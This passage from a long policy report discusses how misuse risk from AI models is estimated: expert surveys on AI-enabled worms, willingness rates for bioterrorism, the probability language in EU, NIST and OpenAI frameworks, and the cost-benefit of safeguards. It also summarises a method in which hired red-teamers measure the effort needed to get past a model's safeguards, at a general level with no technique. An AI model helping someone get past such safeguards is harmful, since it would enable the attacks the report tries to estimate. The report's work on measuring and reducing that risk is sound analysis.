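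The model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, a flaw that Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in part when they say that in retrospect they might have included the number of attackers as a separate factor. Suppose there is an 85% chance that at least one professional would attack in a given year if all of them could. The expected number of attacks is then 1.9 a year. If a random quarter of them can, the expected number is 0.47, which gives a 38% chance of at least one attack, but multiplying 85% by 25% gives 21%. With the superforecasters' 99%, the correct figure is 68% and the product is 25%. Righetti's model of bioterrorism avoids this problem because it counts capable people and applies a willingness rate to each.

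### Estimating the factors or the total

Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly. The median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the AI capability was widely available. The median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. NotPetya was the only worm to cause about $10 billion in damage in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, which suggests a base rate of about 4% a year, and tripling that would give about 12%.

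The calculation from separate factors gave a similar result, $1–10 billion a year in extra damage from the first major worm. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but many of the same people supplied both sets of answers after reading the same 16-page briefing. The direct question about damage also covered every worm in the year, not only the first major one.

Supporters of estimating factors separately argue that this shows where people disagree and what research would help. In the ransomware study, for instance, the separate estimates showed that experts mostly agreed about success but disagreed about numbers. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be checked later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, the analyst knows to look for the mistake.

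Asking respondents for a direct estimate avoids relying on a formula that may be wrong or may leave out something they know. Halstead and Righetti also cite research in which simple forecasting models generally did at least as well as complicated ones, especially when data were scarce. Errors accumulate when factors are multiplied. If each factor is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product of three factors is typically wrong by a factor of about three, and the product of ten by about nine. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product of ten factors is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. A direct estimate may contain errors just as large, but nobody can see where they came from.

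Both methods have difficulty accounting for people who change their behaviour as the risk changes. Consider a criminal who spends $10,000 on each attempt and gains $100,000 if it succeeds. With a 5% chance of success, he loses $5,000 per attempt on average. If AI raises the chance to 15%, he makes an average of $5,000 per attempt, so the attack becomes worth trying. Murray and colleagues recognise that better odds may attract more attackers, but their model does not link the number of attempts to profit. It captures the effect only if the experts considered it when they estimated the number of attempts.

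Defenders can reduce the risk. In the ransomware example, losses rose from $100 million to $540 million. If companies then strengthened their security until the chance of success fell back to 10%, losses would fall to $270 million, even with more groups attacking more often. Murray and colleagues left out such responses because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is a more reasonable assumption for the first few months than for several years.

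The history of worms shows how strongly defenders can respond to attacks. Of the 17 major worms on the list Halstead and Righetti use, 13 appeared from 1999 to 2004. Microsoft then improved its email filters and made security updates much easier to install. One change raised the share of Windows XP users with current updates from 5% to 90%. At the earlier rate, about 41 more major worms would have appeared by the end of 2023, but only four did.

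Halstead and Righetti limit their calculation to the first major attack, partly because they had no good way to model how it would affect later ones. A first attack could prompt governments and companies to improve their defences, or it could inspire imitators. The limit makes the estimate easier to defend but leaves out later attacks, which could cause much of the damage.

Someone who estimates the total directly can allow for profits, defences and imitators, but an outsider can't tell whether they did. A reasonable compromise is to ask for both the total and its components, and have respondents explain any gap between the total and what the components imply. Halstead and Righetti ran their second wave partly so that respondents could update their estimates, but respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other or the researchers beforehand. For future surveys, Halstead and Righetti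 suggest several rounds in which respondents see each other's anonymised reasoning before revising their answers.

New models can also make the comparison outdated. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the specified capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts looked conservative. They could not rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet their test.

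## How likelihood enters decisions about AI models

A company that has built a new AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. EU rules and draft US guidance call for the company to estimate how likely harm is. OpenAI says it makes such estimates, but its main frameworks describe what a model can do and how severe the harm could be, and give no figure for the chance that someone will attempt an attack.

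### What the rules and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, to help show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the code promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It may give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, but it may also just write "unlikely", or use a single label such as "moderate" for the whole risk. A single label can hide the probability, because a likely minor harm and an unlikely disaster might both be rated moderate. GAO found no statement of likelihood, even in words, in 16 of the 17 infrastructure assessments it audited.

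Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, it normally sorts each risk into tiers. It must define these by what a model can do and may also define them by estimated risk, so it doesn't have to set a maximum acceptable probability. It must still take its probability estimate into account before going ahead, and leave a safety margin for error.

The code is more specific about timing, requiring companies to estimate when they will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They may express this estimate as a probability distribution. The forecast is about the company's own technology, though, so a company could make it without knowing anything about attackers.

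For each model, companies send the EU's AI Office a report with their estimates of harm and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies should base the estimates on their tests, their analysis of how a harmful scenario would unfold, and what they learn after release.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of its voluntary guidelines (NIST AI 800-1), recommends that developers list possible threats before they train a model. It recommends that they estimate the likelihood and impact of harm from each threat, in numbers as well as words if possible. The guidelines also advise developers to consider how many attackers there may be, what motivates them, and whether they are willing and able to do harm, and to compare the model with the tools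 attackers already have, so that they count only the risk the model adds.

Someone with all this information could do a calculation like Righetti's, but the recommendation doesn't include a method for measuring willingness. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, had asked the institute to label practices in the first draft "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer, and that label would be fair for this recommendation.

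The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what happened once similar models were in use. Developers could then see whether their estimates were consistently too high or too low, at least for harms common enough to count. NIST, the standards agency that hosted the institute, took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the orders behind the draft.

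### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to harm, that harm must be severe, and the ability must be measurable with tests. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI could apply all five criteria without asking how many people want to cause the harm.

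OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI will not release such a model without safeguards. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. It justifies the High threshold on the grounds that such a model would significantly increase the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. The threshold is therefore based on a belief about likelihood, but the main text does not say how frequent attacks are before or after a model crosses it.

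An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It uses a much lower cut-off of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The difference would greatly affect a probability estimate. Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism, attacks that kill at least 50 people are about 175 times as common as those that kill at least 2,000.

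OpenAI says in this framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons and cyberattacks. But it expresses these estimates as tiers that describe what a model could help someone do, and the chapter on risk contains no percentages. A model that can help novices falls in the same tier whether ten or ten thousand novices want its help. OpenAI may have given the AI Office unpublished figures.

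OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model show how the thresholds work in practice. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could reach both conclusions without knowing how many people would use such a model to attack anyone.

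The thresholds may change. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described the decision as a judgement about whether the protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They were mainly worried about losing control of AI, a risk that depends less on the number of human attackers.

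### How a threshold stands in for a probability

The number of successful attacks a year is roughly N × w, where N is the number of capable people and w is the willingness rate. Researchers can estimate how much a model would increase N by giving it to novices and watching them work, but they can't measure w this way. If w stays the same, a model that makes more people capable leads to more attacks, so a limit on capability also limits the number of attacks.

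A company needs a value for w to know what that limit is. If it would accept one attack a century and sets its threshold at a million capable people, it is assuming, perhaps without stating it, a willingness rate of at most 0.01 per million a year. At a rate of 0.1 per million, the same threshold would allow one attack a decade. At 0.001, it would allow one every thousand years, and the company could have set the threshold ten times higher.

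The same label can also stand for very different likelihoods. Criminals attack computer systems every day, but hardly anyone tries to start an epidemic, so a model rated High for cybersecurity would probably lead to far more attempts than one rated High for biology. Even within biology, a higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices, while its Critical threshold includes helping experts create something new and highly dangerous. At Righetti's willingness rates, 20 million STEM graduates would make 0.6 attacks a year if all of them were capable, and 150,000 biologists would make 0.045. Helping the biologists could still be more dangerous, but only because their attacks might kill more people.

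When OpenAI limits who can use a model, it has to judge how willing those users would be to misuse it. One of the arguments it accepts for releasing a dangerous model is that the people with access will not misuse it. If vetting cut the share of users willing to attack to a hundredth, a company could give a hundred times as many capable people access and expect the same number of attacks. But vetting might mostly exclude careless applicants and still admit a determined attacker with a respectable job.

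### The case for acting without a probability

Signatories of the Code of Practice recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Both positions make sense if evidence of people's willingness to misuse a model is likely to come too late. A company can test a model before releasing it, but may learn how many people wanted to misuse it only after some have tried. Nobody can undo an epidemic, but the company can later remove a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

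Not knowing the willingness rate can also raise the expected number of attacks. Suppose a model makes a million people capable, and the rate is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 attack a year per million capable people. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.03 attacks a year, but the average is 0.28, mostly because of the highest rate. A company that planned for the midpoint would prepare for about a ninth of the attacks it should expect.

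That argument depends on giving the highest rate a one-in-four chance. If the chance were one in a thousand and the other three rates were equally likely, the average would be about 0.04. Someone who calls for precaution because willingness might be high is therefore also judging how probable that is, and others can assess this judgement more easily if it is written down.

A rule based on what a company cannot rule out also works better for capability than for willingness. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra within a month by running more tests. But it has no test that could rule out a high willingness rate, so a rule requiring such a test would apply to every capable model indefinitely. Holding a model back also has dangers, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws in their systems.

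### Whether a safeguard is worth its cost

The cost of a safeguard is usually easier to measure than its benefit. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends weighing the costs of safeguards against their benefits, but a company that knows only that its model is rated High cannot calculate how much harm a safeguard would prevent.

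Righetti provides the missing figures for one case, his hypothetical AI system that would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If each death counts as a loss of about $8.75 million,

12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

which agrees with his own rounded figure of $100 billion. The table applies this to an invented safeguard that would prevent a tenth of the added loss. The last column uses willingness rates a thirtieth as high, close to what the appendix to his paper suggests.

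| | Righetti's main rates | Rates thirty times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by AI each year | $105 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Loss the safeguard prevents | $10.5 billion | $350 million |
| Net benefit if it costs $1 billion a year | $9.5 billion | −$650 million |
| Net benefit if it costs $100 million a year | $10.4 billion | $250 million |

A capability test would give the same result in both columns. That result is enough to justify the cheaper safeguard, which is worth its cost in both. The billion-dollar safeguard is worth its cost only if willingness is more than about a tenth of Righetti's main estimates. For biologists and STEM graduates, a tenth of the main estimate is the lower bound of his 90% interval, so the safeguard is very probably worth its cost if those intervals are right. The lower figure in his appendix would reverse the decision. Thresholds without probabilities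 therefore work best for cheap precautions and worst for decisions such as withholding a valuable model.

The benefit also depends on what other companies do. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. To judge the overall risk, it would have to estimate how many attackers its safeguards were still stopping. In the example, if 90% of those attackers switched to the rival's model, the expensive safeguard would prevent only $1.05 billion in losses a year, barely more than it costs.

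### Comparing an average loss with a catastrophe

Righetti also compares his $100 billion with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and concludes that his hypothetical AI system would meet it. He reads the definition as setting a threshold of $100 billion, but OpenAI's phrase is "hundreds of billions of dollars", which a strict reader would take to mean at least $200 billion. His conclusion also depends on which estimate is used. The median figures from the experts and forecasters who reviewed his model rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, which implies an added loss of about $52.5 billion, below both thresholds.

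Even with an agreed figure, an expected yearly loss differs from the damage a single event would cause. In Righetti's scenario, about 99 years in 100 would have no epidemic. If one occurred, it would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. At $8.75 million per death, the loss would be $875 billion even at the bottom of that range. Such an epidemic would count as severe harm whether or not the attacker used AI. AI changes the probability of an epidemic, but the definition of severe harm does not include probability.

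Average yearly harm can also exceed the threshold when no single event comes near it. A million frauds a year costing $105,000 each would add up to $105 billion. OpenAI's 2026 framework avoids this confusion for its lower threshold by counting only the harm from a single incident.

A fair comparison must specify how often a severe event would be tolerable. If OpenAI accepted a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an event costing $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. Righetti's $105 billion is about a thousand times that, equivalent to slightly more than one $100 billion event every year. If his estimate is roughly right, his comparison therefore understates the case for safeguards on such a system.

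Risk estimates can be compared with the categories in the UK's National Risk Register, which keeps probability separate from damage. Righetti says the AI system would move the risk into a more concerning category in frameworks like the register. The register's likelihood bands for malicious attacks cover two years, so the yearly estimates must first be converted to two-year probabilities.

| Estimate | Chance in one year | Chance in two years | UK likelihood band |
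|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without the AI system | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.2–1% |
| Righetti, with it | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1–5% |
| Reviewers' median, without it | 0.1% | 0.2% | Border of the lowest two |
| Reviewers' median, with it | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1–5% |

Righetti's estimate moves up one band. The reviewers' estimate ends in the same band, although they put the added loss in dollars at half of his figure, so the band depends less than the dollar figure on whose estimate one uses. But the uncertainty is still large, since his 90% interval with the AI system runs from 0.3% to 24% over two years and overlaps three bands. Knowing the band also isn't enough to decide what to do about the risk, because that depends on how much a safeguard would reduce it.

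### From safeguard tests to prevented attacks

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with colleagues at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on a way to estimate that reduction. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the company's own training runs.

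The developer first hires people to play the attacker and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It can test each safeguard separately and combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards would slow a real attacker. It enters that estimate into a model of misuse, along with capability test results and an analysis of the threat, to estimate how many attackers the extra effort would discourage and how much risk remains. The developer can then compare that risk with a limit it has set in advance.

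Safeguards can reduce risk by delaying attacks, because some attackers would give up. In Righetti's figures, about 32% of those who put in a month would last three months, and 8% would last a year. Safeguards that raised the effort needed for an attack from one month to three, and had no other effect, would therefore prevent 68% of successful attacks. Raising it to a year would prevent 92%.

To calculate these percentages, the developer needs to know how long attackers persist, but not how many there are. To estimate the number of attacks prevented, it also needs to know how many people would try without the safeguards, how skilled they are, and what they could achieve without AI. A 68% reduction would prevent about one attack every 150 years if the rate without safeguards were 0.01 a year, and about two every three years if it were one a year. To estimate the harm prevented, the developer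 also needs the expected harm from each successful attack.

These inputs can change after release. The AI Security Institute expects people to find new ways around safeguards, and more people to try. It recommends that developers keep measuring them, for example by paying people who report weaknesses, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a developer has set a limit of 0.005 successful attacks a year and believes that its safeguards have reduced the rate from 0.01 to 0.0032. If someone publishes a method that removes the delay, the estimate returns to 0.01 and the developer knows it has to act. But if the developer had underestimated the number of willing attackers tenfold, the true rate would have been 0.032 from the start, more than six times the limit, and testing the safeguards would not have revealed the error.
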